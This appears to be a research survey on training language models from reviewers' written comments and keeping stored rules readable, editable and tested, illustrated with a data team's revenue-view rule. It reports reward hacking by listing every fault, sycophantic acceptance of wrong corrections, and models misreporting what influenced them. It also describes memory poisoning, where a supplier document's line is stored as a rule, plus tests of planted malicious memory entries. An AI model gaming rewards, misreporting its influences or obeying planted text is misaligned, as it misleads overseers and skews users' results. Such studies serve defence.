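P(answer | request, comment) ∝ p₀(answer | request) × P(comment | request, answer)

p₀ is the original model's probability. Suppose the data team's model uses the certified view in 20% of its revenue queries and the raw table in the rest. The reviewer writes "right source" on 90% of the first kind and, through oversight, on 5% of the second. Putting "right source" in front of a request should then raise the share of queries on the certified view to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%.

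Under this formula, if the model has never used the certified view, the view's starting probability is practically zero, and no comment can raise it much. Luo and colleagues hope to get around this limit because a language model can combine ideas from different comments. After learning from "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong", it may be able to produce something both correct and fast.

In a second stage, the model answers new requests with a favorable comment in front, and a reviewer comments on each answer. Training then pairs each answer with the reviewer's comment instead of the favorable one, so the model learns where its answers fell short.

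In the experiments, GPT-5-nano acted as the reviewer and gave both a comment and a score, so training on comments could be compared directly with reinforcement learning from scores. The learner was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On five sets of math problems, its average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 38.7% with comments and 38.4% with scores. On more general reasoning questions, comments reached 47.8%, and the best method using scores reached 47.5%. Comments therefore worked about as well as scores. They had little room to do better on math, because a score captures most of what matters about a solution that is simply right or wrong.

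Luo and colleagues also varied the quality of the comments. In a separate, less intensive setup, training on detailed comments like a professional reviewer's led to 35.3% accuracy, compared with 32.8% for casual comments like an ordinary user's. This result is encouraging for teams whose reviewers write little, although a model wrote both kinds of comments.

The trained model responded to what the comments said. It solved 68.5% of the problems in one test set when given a favorable comment first, but 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent and incomplete. Comments about length made training unstable. When favorable comments included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, received more of that praise, and shortened its answers further. Removing the comments about length solved the problem. A team that often asks for shorter answers would need to watch for the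 same effect.

### Learning to do without the comment

A feedback-conditional policy still needs a comment before each request. Song and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF, February 2026), removes that need. During training, the model attempts a problem, reads a comment on its attempt, and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts mostly teaches the model to use comments and does little to improve its first attempt. RLTF has two ways of improving the first attempt.

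*Self-distillation* trains the model to write its second answer on the first try. For each second answer, it calculates

advantage = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

and changes the probability of giving that answer to the original request accordingly. Suppose the model makes eight first attempts at a query, of which two are correct, and all eight second attempts are correct. The advantage of each second attempt is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so training makes all of them more likely. The usual calculation subtracts the average of the second attempts instead. That gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing even though the comments worked perfectly.

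A second answer that fails gets a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Fine-tuning only on correct second answers, as ILF does for code, is a special case in which the model learns nothing from failures. This approach did worse in Song and colleagues' tests.

Strictly speaking, each update should also correct for the model having seen the comment when it wrote the second answer. The correction is a product of ratios, one for each token. If each ratio were 1.05, a 200-token answer would get a weight of about 17,000, and a few such answers would dominate training. Song and colleagues found that leaving out the correction made training more stable and improved the results.

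In the other method, *feedback prediction*, the model learns from rewards and also learns to predict the comment on its own answer. This helps most when success is rare. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, rewards convey almost nothing about the other 999, but each of those failures still gets a comment. A model that can predict the comment "this counts refunded orders" has learned something about the mistake, even if it can't yet avoid it.

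The table shows results for the first attempt, made without any comment. LLM judges scored the creative writing out of 10.

| Task | Untrained | Rewards only | Rewards, with comments between attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
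| Math problems (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Other writing (WritingBench) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were large for puzzles and stories, where the training and test tasks were similar, and small for math and other kinds of writing. A team should therefore collect comments on the kind of work it wants to improve.

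To check whether the content of the comments mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on the liar puzzles and the math problems. The model had a second attempt in both versions, so this is more direct evidence than the comparison with rewards that written reasons help.

However, the comments came from a Qwen model about 30 times the size of the learner. Some of the benefit may have come from the larger model's ability to solve the problems, passed on through its comments. The result is still relevant to teams because a human expert also knows more than the learner, but an expert can't comment on every attempt in a long training run. The data team would probably need a model to write most of the comments, guided by the reviewer's standards.

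### Learning to accept corrections

Reviewers can also correct a model during a conversation, but the model doesn't always use the correction. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes repeated a wrong answer after a precise correction. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), they trained the model to use corrections better, without teaching it any particular correction.

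One method pairs a student model with a teacher, which can be a copy of the same model. The teacher sees the correct solution or the results of hidden tests, and gives hints without revealing the answer. The student gets a reward of 1 if it solves the problem within a set number of turns, and 0 otherwise. In a related check on several current models, the teacher appeared to reveal the solution in 0.3% of cases.

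After this training on math, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult math problems with a teacher's help. The skill also carried over to other subjects. With a teacher's hints, the model's average score on visual puzzles, programming and linguistics problems rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while training on single attempts left it unchanged. About two-thirds of that gain came from linguistics, where the score rose from 42% to 56%. Scores on visual puzzles and programming rose by three to four points. On ten interactive tasks without a teacher, the average rose by almost five points, but the score on a code editing test fell slightly.

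A companion study by some of the same researchers, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), tested a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. After training on conversations of up to four turns, the model kept improving over ten turns. A stronger teacher made little difference during training but gave noticeably more useful hints once the model was in use. A team could therefore train with cheap simulated comments and save its experts' feedback for when the model is in use.

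Cook and colleagues also trained the model to ask questions by inserting useful ones into some of its practice conversations before reinforcement learning began. On tasks where the user revealed the requirements bit by bit, the trained model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification and guessed too early far less often. The data team would benefit from a model that asks "Which quarter?" before writing the query.

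A model that accepts corrections easily may also accept wrong ones. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on complete comments can learn to follow them indiscriminately, and Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy. Their teacher worked from the correct answer, so the student had little chance to learn when to disagree. Real reviewers are less reliable, so a team using this kind of training could include some mistaken comments and reward the model for keeping a correct answer despite them.

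Learning from a conversation is also temporary. Klissarov and colleagues' model can apply a comment such as "use the certified view" to fix the current query, but it will need the same comment in the next conversation unless the team stores it. They describe turning such short-term adaptation into lasting knowledge as an unsolved problem.

### Reward models that explain their choices

Developers can also use comments to train the reward model, so that the comments affect how it scores every answer. A *generative reward model* writes a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers usually reward it for choosing the same answer as the human reviewer, but with only two options, it can do so even when its critique is wrong.

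*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) measured how often reward models choose the correct answer but give different reasons from a human reviewer. In one example, a reward model called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. When the models chose correctly, their critiques failed to match the reviewer's main points 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a smaller model trained as a reward model.

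Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes, since CH-Wang and colleagues found that human annotators rarely give matching reasons either. A reward model that finds a real fault the reviewer didn't mention would count as wrong here.

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, adds a reward for matching the human critique. A language model extracts the main points from both critiques, ignoring minor ones, and calculates an F1 score. This combines the share of the reward model's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the reward model found. The total reward is

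- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the choice is wrong
- 1 if the choice is right but the F1 score is 0.5 or lower
- 1 + λ if the choice is right and the F1 score is above 0.5

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the value of a good critique. Wang and colleagues rejected a simpler measure that counts only how many of the human's points appear, because it encouraged reward hacking. A model could score well on it by listing every fault it could think of.

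Human critiques also make the grader more accurate. On 49 hand-labeled examples, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human label 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with a human one. For the data team, a short comment from the reviewer could make an inexpensive LLM judge much more reliable.

Two small models chose more accurately when trained with this reward than when trained on the choices alone. Few preference datasets include human-written critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward where there is no such critique. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the reward model's critiques change as it learns. Results with MetaRM were comparable to those with human critiques for all the data.

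MetaRM reduces each critique to a number, which discards most of what the reviewer wrote. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October, keep more of it by turning human critiques into rubrics. One model learns to write a list of points that a good critique of two particular answers should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score is

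2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it, which discourages guessing.

The list is useful even when all the reward model's attempts choose the wrong answer. Those attempts all receive a reward of zero, so the model can't learn from the differences between them. In that case, EnGRICH shows the model which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the right choice, and lets it try again. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the old one.

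Li and colleagues used 12,000 examples with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference. Their reward models beat those trained with RM-NLHF on all seven benchmarks. The benchmarks measure how well a reward model chooses between answers, so they don't show how much a language model would improve from training on its scores. Ye and Benton address that question more directly with reward models that also learn from an expert's feedback.

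For the data team, a reward model of this kind could avoid confusing the table with the quarter as the reason a query was rejected. If the corrected query differs from the rejected one in both, a preference alone doesn't show which difference mattered. The critique "uses the raw orders table" shows that the table did, and the reward model would lose points for attributing the choice only to Q3.

### Training on principles

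Written reasons may also help a lesson carry over to new situations. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in "Teaching Claude Why". Training a model on cases much like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its results on that test, but not in separate audits of its behavior. A model trained to advise people on their ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving on the test, even though there it had to make the choices itself. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why.

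These reasons were a developer's own principles, not reviewers' comments on particular outputs. The advice and stories also differed from the test cases in more than their explanations, so the reasons alone may not explain the improvement. Still, besides corrected queries, the data team could train its model on examples of the model explaining to an analyst why refunded orders make the raw total too high. If the explanation carries over, the model should also handle refunds correctly in reports that no reviewer has commented on. The team could test this by holding back one type of report from training.

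## Letting people read, edit and delete the instructions

Nobody can read a model's weights to find out what it learned from a reviewer. A team can read a stored instruction because it is plain text, but reading it is only part of controlling it. Control requires four properties.

| Property | What a person can do | A check for the data team |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Understand the instruction | Ask a new analyst when the certified revenue view applies |
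| Traceable | Find the comment behind it | Open the rejected query and the reviewer's comment |
| Editable | Change it and see behavior change | Name a different view in the rule and request a revenue report |
| Governing | Tell whether it really determines the output | Make the same request with and without the rule |

A rule that people can read may not affect the output. The model may never load the file that contains the rule, or may load it and not follow the rule, as agents did with many of the instructions that Voria and colleagues checked. The model may also follow a rule for some other reason. If the database describes the revenue view as "official figures", the model may choose that view even without the rule, in which case deleting the rule will change nothing. Because a model's answers vary, the team should run the check in the last row several times.

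### A record for each rule

A short record can support all four properties. This one is for the data team's rule, with invented names and dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Use the certified revenue view, revenue_certified, in every revenue query. Count cancelled orders from the raw orders table. |
| Reason | The raw table still includes refunded orders. |
| Scope | Revenue reports in every folder, for all analysts |
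| Source comment | "Use the certified revenue view, not the raw orders table. And this report is for Q3." (with a link to the rejected query) |
| Author | The reviewer, from a model's draft |
| Approver | The person who maintains the view |
| Date and version | October 5, 2026, version 1 |
| Test cases | Revenue by region must use the view. A count of cancelled orders must use the raw table. A list of customers with no phone number must stay the same. |

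Only the rule's text has to go into the model's context. The rest is for the people who maintain the rule. They can check the full source comment to see that somebody left out the Q3 sentence on purpose, and to spot anything the drafting model added. An analyst with a question about an exception can look up who approved the rule and ask them. The test cases show whether an edit worked and whether the rule still makes a difference.

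Suppose somebody renames the view revenue_official. If the rule is in the context, the team changes the name, the approver accepts version 2, and the next query uses it. The team then reruns the test cases and searches for other copies of the old name. A past query retrieved as an example could lead the model to use the old name again, and an LLM judge with the old name in its rubric would reject correct queries. A query that uses the old name will return an error if the old view is gone, but it will return outdated figures if the view still exists and is no longer updated.

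If the team trained the rule into the weights, editing the record won't change the model, which will keep writing revenue_certified. The team could add the new name to the context, but the model might still follow its trained habit. The team could also retrain an earlier copy of the model, which requires a list of the training examples that came from this rule. The easiest fix may be to leave the model alone and keep the old name in the database as an alias for the new view.

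### Editable profiles in recommender systems

Controlling a system through editable text has roots in research on movie and product recommendations. A recommender usually represents a person's tastes as an embedding, which the person cannot read or correct. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed a short written profile instead. In their example, a system infers from a person's ratings that they dislike romantic comedies. The person changes this to say they like the more refined ones, and adds that they have already seen every Pixar movie.

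The profile has to be the system's only information about the person's tastes. An earlier recommender by two of the same researchers and a colleague showed people sentences about their preferences but also used numerical weights that the sentences left out, so users could read the profile without learning everything behind a recommendation. Radlinski and colleagues also suggest separating preferences the person has confirmed from those the system has only inferred. A team could likewise mark rules that a model drafted and nobody has approved.

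A system that relies only on a text profile cannot use anything the profile leaves out. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a recommender that builds profiles from people's reviews. It missed preferences that the reviews seldom mentioned, and most of its profiles contained only likes.

In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing a profile changes the recommendations as intended. They wrote profiles from people's movie ratings, then added a sentence asking for more or less of a genre or a type of content. The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as movies in which a dog dies, with ten users for each. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 100 movies, half of which fitted the request, before and after the edit.

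Most edits changed the rankings as requested, but only slightly. Asking for more of a topic moved the rankings in the right direction for 89 of the 94 topics, and asking for less did so for 76. The researchers measured the effect by the chance that a movie with the topic ranks above one without it. Asking for more raised that chance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. For movies in which a dog dies, asking for less lowered it by only 0.1 points.

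One cause was that the model didn't know which movies had the feature. When Zhou and colleagues noted in each movie's description whether it had the feature, requests for less of it lowered the figure by 16.8 points. Similarly, the data team's model can't follow a rule about certified views if it can't tell which views are certified. Leftover text may also have interfered, since rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence to the old one.

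In a version that ranked movies by embedding similarity, edits requesting less of something raised its ranking by 4.7 points, probably because any mention of a topic, even a negative one, brings the profile closer to movies about it. A team that retrieves past queries by embedding should watch for the same problem, since an instruction like "Don't use the raw orders table" could bring up examples that use that table.

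Language models made all of these edits or filled in templates, so the tests don't show how well people would do. Radlinski and colleagues note that users of early document-filtering systems didn't get better results by editing their profiles, although those profiles were more like keyword lists than sentences.

### Principles extracted from preferences

A team that has only pairwise preferences can still get a readable list of rules. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles (a "constitution") that lets a language model reproduce the reviewers' choices. Their method has five steps:

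1. A model sees each pair and the reviewer's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar principles by their embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The method drops principles that rarely apply or don't help, and keeps those with the largest surplus of correct votes over incorrect ones.

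To test whether the principles could override a model's own preferences, the researchers reversed every choice in a set of human preference data. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time by default, and 66% of the time with principles learned from 65 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so readable principles don't always control a model's choices.

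The principles can reveal habits that a team would rather not teach. In two large collections of human preferences, a principle favoring "overly lengthy" answers matched about 57% of the choices. An editor could delete such a principle before anyone used the list. But Findeis and colleagues warn that the reviewers may never have had such a principle in mind, and that a different list might explain their choices just as well. An editor can therefore trace a principle to the reviewers' choices but not to their reasons, which comments on the original outputs would provide.

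In a follow-up, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) examined how much the written list determines which answer is chosen. The team includes two of the original researchers. They applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a model voted for an answer under each principle separately, and the majority won. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

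Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both rated a principle relevant, their judgments of which answer it favored matched about 73% of the time. Two runs of the same model matched about 81% of the time, so part of the disagreement is noise. A team that switches models should therefore rerun its test cases even if the rules haven't changed.

A list also leaves open which rule to follow when two conflict, as the data team's rule for counting cancelled orders conflicts with "Never query raw tables". The model then chooses between them, and the list doesn't show that choice. Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model can also fill gaps with its own criteria, so it may reach the right answer for reasons that aren't on the list. Rewriting weak principles raised agreement between the two methods to 78%.

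The team could rank its rules instead. In the same study, a program that always followed the most accurate relevant principle matched 62.5% of human choices with the rewritten list, compared with 65.5% for a language model that read the whole list. The program was slightly less accurate, but anyone can check its decisions. Ranking wouldn't settle the data team's conflict, though, because neither rule should always win.

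### Changing an assistant's memory by asking

People often try to edit an assistant's memory by telling it to change or forget something. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They told an assistant a series of related facts, then asked it to change one and forget another. They counted an edit as successful only if the assistant had known the original answer and afterwards gave only the updated one, including for facts that depended on the change.

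None of the five memory systems carried out more than 3.66% of the edits. One carried out 47% of the deletions, another 19%, and the other three none. Some of those zeros reflect the test setup. For example, one product can delete a record by its number, but the researchers' connection to it didn't include that function. Still, even systems designed to forget on request usually failed to do so.

Asking an assistant what it remembers isn't reliable either. On a test of how completely and accurately assistants described their stored memories, scores ranged from 66% to 84%. A team should therefore read and edit the instructions where they are stored, rather than rely on the assistant's account of them.

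Letting people read, edit and delete instructions helps only if they can find the controls. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that developers should be required to let users inspect and edit an agent's memory without searching through layers of settings.

Even with direct access, checking memories one at a time is tedious. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases where people had told an assistant something they later wanted it to forget. They sorted these into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences that standard lists of sensitive data leave out. They then built FENCE, which lets users choose categories in advance and keeps conversations in those categories out of the assistant's memory.

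Fifteen people tried both FENCE and deleting memories afterwards. They described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy, and felt they better understood what the assistant would remember. These are a small group's impressions, and the study concerned private information rather than work rules, but the approach would suit a team too. A standing rule such as "never store a correction to a single report's dates" would spare the data team from deleting the Q3 remark every time it comes up.

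### Keeping instructions accurate

Teams maintain their instructions, mostly by adding to them. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the history of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents. Depending on the tool, developers had changed 59% to 67% of the files in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The typical gap between changes was one to three days.

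In a sample of 100 later commits, the researchers counted 78 additions of instructions, 32 revisions and 19 deletions. The typical commit deleted fewer than 15 words. Files that grow this way collect rules that no longer apply. A review date in each record would prompt someone to check whether the rule is still needed.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared 3,602 instruction files with the code they describe. It checked two kinds of statement, those that name a file or folder and those that restrict which parts of the code may import others.

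The researchers estimate that only 2.2% of the 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instructions were real errors. When developers moved or deleted something that an instruction file mentioned, they eventually corrected 61% of the outdated mentions, usually in the same commit. The mentions they missed tended to stay wrong, and had typically been wrong for about two months when the study ended. The study followed most mentions for less than two months, so it can't show how accurate the instruction files will be after several years.

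The import rules were much less accurate. The code was already breaking at least 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. For 26 of them, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One team told agents not to import one library into its business code, which already imported it in 107 places.

Many of these rules seem to describe the code a team wants rather than the code it has. Such a rule can be sensible for new work, but an agent reads it alongside 107 counterexamples in the existing code. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. If the data team still has 40 old reports built on the raw table, its rule should include "older reports still use the raw table; don't copy them".

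There is some evidence that updating a rule helps. Ghimire and Damian cite Cai and colleagues, who studied 160 rule updates in real projects and found that the affected code followed the rules more often afterwards. Developers may have fixed the code themselves when they updated the rule, so the improvement doesn't prove that agents responded to the new text.

### Who may add a rule

Changing a rule that applies to everyone should take more oversight than changing a personal preference. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) argues that users should have complete control over what an agent remembers, including the right to delete particular memories. On a team, that could let one analyst delete the revenue rule for everyone else. It would be better to let each analyst manage their own preferences, such as column order, and let anyone propose a shared rule,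 which the person responsible for the subject then approves. For the revenue rule, that person is whoever maintains the view.

An agent may propose rules too, but it shouldn't approve its own. This is a practical concern because about a quarter of the instruction files that Ghimire and Damian studied showed signs that an agent had helped create them. If the file is in version control, the team can require a named person to approve every change, as many teams already do for code.

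Approval also protects against rules that come from outsiders. An agent that reads customer emails or web pages might store a sentence from one of them as a rule. Suppose a supplier's document contains the line "always exclude returns from this supplier's totals". If the agent saves it, every later report will make that supplier look better than it should, and the rule will look like all the others.

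Goel and colleagues tested how stored text of this kind affects an assistant by placing misleading or malicious entries in its memory. They ran 360 attacks of six types. Without protection, the assistant resisted 40% of them in its answers. When a language model screened each entry before storage, this rose to 85%, but 54 attacks still succeeded. Screening entries as the system retrieved them worked about as well, at 82%. The researchers supplied the harmful entries themselves, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could get one stored.

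Checking where a team's proposed rules come from is safer than trying to recognize bad text. The system could accept proposals only from the comments of known reviewers and treat everything else an agent reads as information. Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should enforce such limits because an agent will use whatever helps with its task and can be misled. Teams should also check who can use shortcuts such as Cursor's "remember" command, especially in public projects where strangers can comment.

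### Deletion for privacy

Retiring a rule and deleting personal information are different tasks. When the data team retires a rule, it should keep the old version so that anyone who finds a strange figure in last year's report can see which rule applied at the time. But a reviewer's comment may mention a customer by name, and a full version history would keep that name too. The team can keep the rule, delete the comment from the current record and its history, and note who deleted it and when.

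Deleting something from a search index may leave other copies behind. In tests by Goel and colleagues, the memory system with the best deletion score hides a memory from search but keeps it in a raw log. Its confirmation of a deletion covers only the entries it hid, not other mentions of the same information. The data team could have such mentions in retrieved examples, test cases, backups and training data.

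Keeping information out in the first place is more dependable, but not perfect. Goel and colleagues gave a model written policies such as "Do not retain the user's health information" and had it screen facts before storage. At most 15.6% of the prohibited facts got through, but the screen also blocked about the same share of permitted ones. To avoid losing useful rules, a team could use such a screen to flag comments for a person to check rather than block them.

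Deleting a comment doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so the team should take out names and other personal details before training. The rule about the certified view, for example, is just as useful without the name of the customer whose refund exposed the mistake.

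## Checking whether stored rules work in practice

Making the same request with and without a rule shows whether the rule can affect the output. To find out whether the rule is useful in daily work, a team has to track it after storing it, because the situation it covers may never come up again. Published tests of code review offer limited help. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, examined 104 papers and criticized their reliance on uncalibrated metrics and how little of the testing involved running the code.

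Asada and colleagues traced the stored rules of Kleene, the code reviewer at GA technologies, through 65 days of use in the summer of 2026. Because they had built Kleene, they could also read the comments it drafted but withheld.

### How Kleene creates and applies its rules

Kleene's rules come from comments that developers left on their colleagues' code. A language model first discards comments that are too specific or not valuable enough. The pipeline then tests whether a model would have made the reviewer's point without help:

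1. The pipeline restores the code that the reviewer saw and hides the comment.
2. A model reviews the code in up to three attempts, with a neutral prompt.
3. An LLM judge decides whether any attempt raised the same issue as the reviewer.
4. If one did, the pipeline drops the comment. If none did, a model drafts a rule from it.

This step keeps out rules that would take up space without adding anything. Of 974 comment threads with a recorded test, the model missed the reviewer's point in 627, or 64%. Similarly, the data team wouldn't need its revenue rule if the model already chose the certified view every time.

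A model that needed a rule once may not need it again, though. The test also depends on the judge. If the judge is too strict about what counts as the same issue, the team will store rules the model didn't need.

Developers run Kleene on their own code before colleagues review it. One of its agents reads a list of when each rule applies, opens the rules that seem relevant, and drafts comments, naming the rule behind each one. The agent gives a comment only if it can answer yes to three questions: could the problem cause a fault or extra work later, would it affect other people who write similar code, and would the reasons persuade the developer?

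### From stored rule to changed code

Over the 65 days, 464 rules had at least one chance to be used, meaning the agent ran in the rule's repository while the rule was in place. Asada and colleagues counted how many of these rules reached each later stage.

| Stage | Rules | Share | Why other rules may have stopped before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a chance to be used | 464 | 100% | |
| Named in a draft comment | 259 | 55.8% | The situation never arose, the agent didn't open the rule, or it found nothing wrong |
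| Named in a comment that Kleene didn't withhold | 195 | 42.0% | The agent decided that the comment wasn't worth showing |
| Named in such a comment with a recorded code change | 94 | 20.3% | The developer declined, or ended the session without recording a decision |

Developers didn't necessarily agree with all 94 rules in the last row, because Kleene changes the code itself in automatic mode. Only 77 of the 94 had a recorded change in a session where the developer made the decisions. Kleene's other agents also sometimes flagged the same line, so the change might have happened without the rule. For 73 of the 94 rules, at least one change was to a line that no other agent flagged.

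The largest drop came before any comment named a rule, and Kleene's records don't show why. They include the rule the agent named, but not the rules it opened and set aside. A team can avoid this gap by logging which rules were in the context, which ones the model judged relevant, whether the output followed them, and what the reviewer decided.

Logging whether the output followed the rule matters because a model may have the right rule and still break it. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents given only the rules relevant to their task still had violation rates of 49.8% to 84.7% on one benchmark, depending on the model. Checking the agents' work and intervening lowered these rates by 15 to 16 percentage points.

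Knowing in advance which rules will be useful would save a team work. Asada and colleagues tried to predict this from a rule's length, its number of triggering conditions, and whether it contained code or a concrete example. Keeping the top-ranked half of the rules in each repository would have retained 53.8% of those that later produced a comment Kleene didn't withhold, compared with 49.2% for a random half. The difference could be due to chance.

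Usage counts can also make a busy project look as if it has good rules. Each of the 33 rules in one repository had 77 chances to be used, while each of the 29 in another had five. A prediction based only on the number of chances looked fairly accurate across the company, but did no better than guessing within a repository. The data team should therefore compare its revenue rule with rules that had a similar number of chances.

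### Rules that go unnamed by chance

Some useful rules will go unnamed through bad luck. Suppose a team has N rules and its model names a rule C times in total, with each citation equally likely to go to any rule. A given rule misses one citation with probability 1 − 1/N, and misses all of them with probability (1 − 1/N)^C. The expected number of unnamed rules is therefore

N(1 − 1/N)^C

Even if all 30 rules were equally useful, about four would still be uncited on average after 60 citations (30 × (29/30)^60 ≈ 3.9). The average would be about 11 after 30 citations and below one after 120.

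Asada and colleagues applied the formula to each of the 16 repositories and got an expected total of 130 unnamed rules, but the actual number was 205. The extra 75 may not be useless either, because some situations come up far more often than others. At GA technologies, the 50 most-named rules received 62.5% of all citations.

When some rules are used much more often than others, it takes many more citations for every rule to appear. Suppose ten of the 30 rules receive 80% of the citations and the other 20 share the rest equally. After 60 citations, about 11 rules would still be uncited, although each of them applies now and then. For a rule that receives 1% of citations, it takes about 300 citations across all rules to reach a 95% chance that it has been cited at least once.

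A data team's rule for year-end adjustments may go uncited for months and then prevent a serious mistake. Before deleting a rule that the model hasn't cited, the team should give the model a request the rule applies to and check whether it follows the rule. This takes minutes, while waiting for enough citations could take years.

### What a citation does and doesn't establish

Even when the model names a rule, the rule may have contributed nothing. One of Kleene's rules is that developers should move repeated logic into a shared definition. In a later comment, the model named this rule and said it applied, but requested no change because a note in the code and a linked issue already recorded the duplication. A usage count would include this comment on the same terms as one that led to a fault being fixed.

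Asada and colleagues read all 103 comments that named any of 12 rules. They had picked 24 of these as examples of requests and of withheld drafts. Of the other 79, 45 requested no change, and 27 of those 45 said that the rule applied. Some postponed the change, and others said that the code already met the rule's aim. The 12 rules aren't a random sample, since the researchers chose only from rules with both kinds of comment. The proportions may differ for other rules, but a citation count clearly mixes very different events.

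A citation also doesn't show that the later comment gives the reviewer's own reason. The 103 comments gave 56 clauses from the 12 rules as reasons. Reviewers had explicitly stated only 2 of these clauses in their threads. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something the reviewers had written, and the researchers found no source for the other 16. A model sorted the clauses, and one of the researchers later judged the sorting sound for 11 of the 12 rules.

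In one case, a reviewer suggested setting a maximum and minimum for the number of IDs in a request. The extracted rule kept this suggestion and added the explanation that, without an upper limit, the number of queries, loops and external calls grows with the list of IDs. Two months later, Kleene cited this explanation in a comment on code that sent an error notification for every record in a loop. The records include a code change after that comment. However, the researchers found nothing in the reviewer's thread that matched the explanation.

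The added reason may well be correct, and the reviewer may have had it in mind. But a team that counts this as a reviewer's standard spreading through the company is crediting the reviewer with something a model wrote, and it may be enforcing a standard that nobody agreed to.

Models are also unreliable when they report what influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 11 leading models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, then asking each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if a model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats.

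Nine of the models acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often (71% and 55%), but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference (65% and 23%). A suggested answer is different from a work rule, so these rates may not apply to Kleene. Still, they are a reason to compare outputs with and without a rule instead of trusting the model's account.

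An agent's assessment of its own rules can be badly wrong too. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write down lessons after each task and read them before later ones. One lesson was to always give a non-empty answer when completing a task. The model that reviewed the agent's work marked this lesson as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. But many tasks required no answer. With this lesson and similar ones in its context, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them.

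Pham and colleagues used a randomized experiment, instead of the agent's opinion, to choose which lessons to keep. They sorted the lessons into eight groups and, for each practice task, decided at random whether to include each group. Average success with a group minus average success without it estimates that group's effect, because only chance determined which tasks included it. They kept the groups that helped and repeated the process for several sets of lessons. They then tested the reduced sets, the complete sets, and no lessons at all on fresh practice tasks, and used whichever did best. Average success with this method was 66.9 out of 100, compared with 55.5 for a complete set, 54.1 for no lessons, and 53.8 when the agent chose which lessons to keep.

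They tested lessons in groups because the effect of a single lesson is usually too small to distinguish from noise. If an agent succeeds about half the time, 300 runs give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for the difference in success rate with and without a lesson. The data team can avoid much of this noise by measuring the behavior its rule is supposed to change. If one request in ten is about revenue, the rule will barely affect the success rate over all requests. But it might raise the share of revenue queries that use the certified view from 20% to nearly 100%, which a small test would detect.

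### Comparing the rule with the original comment

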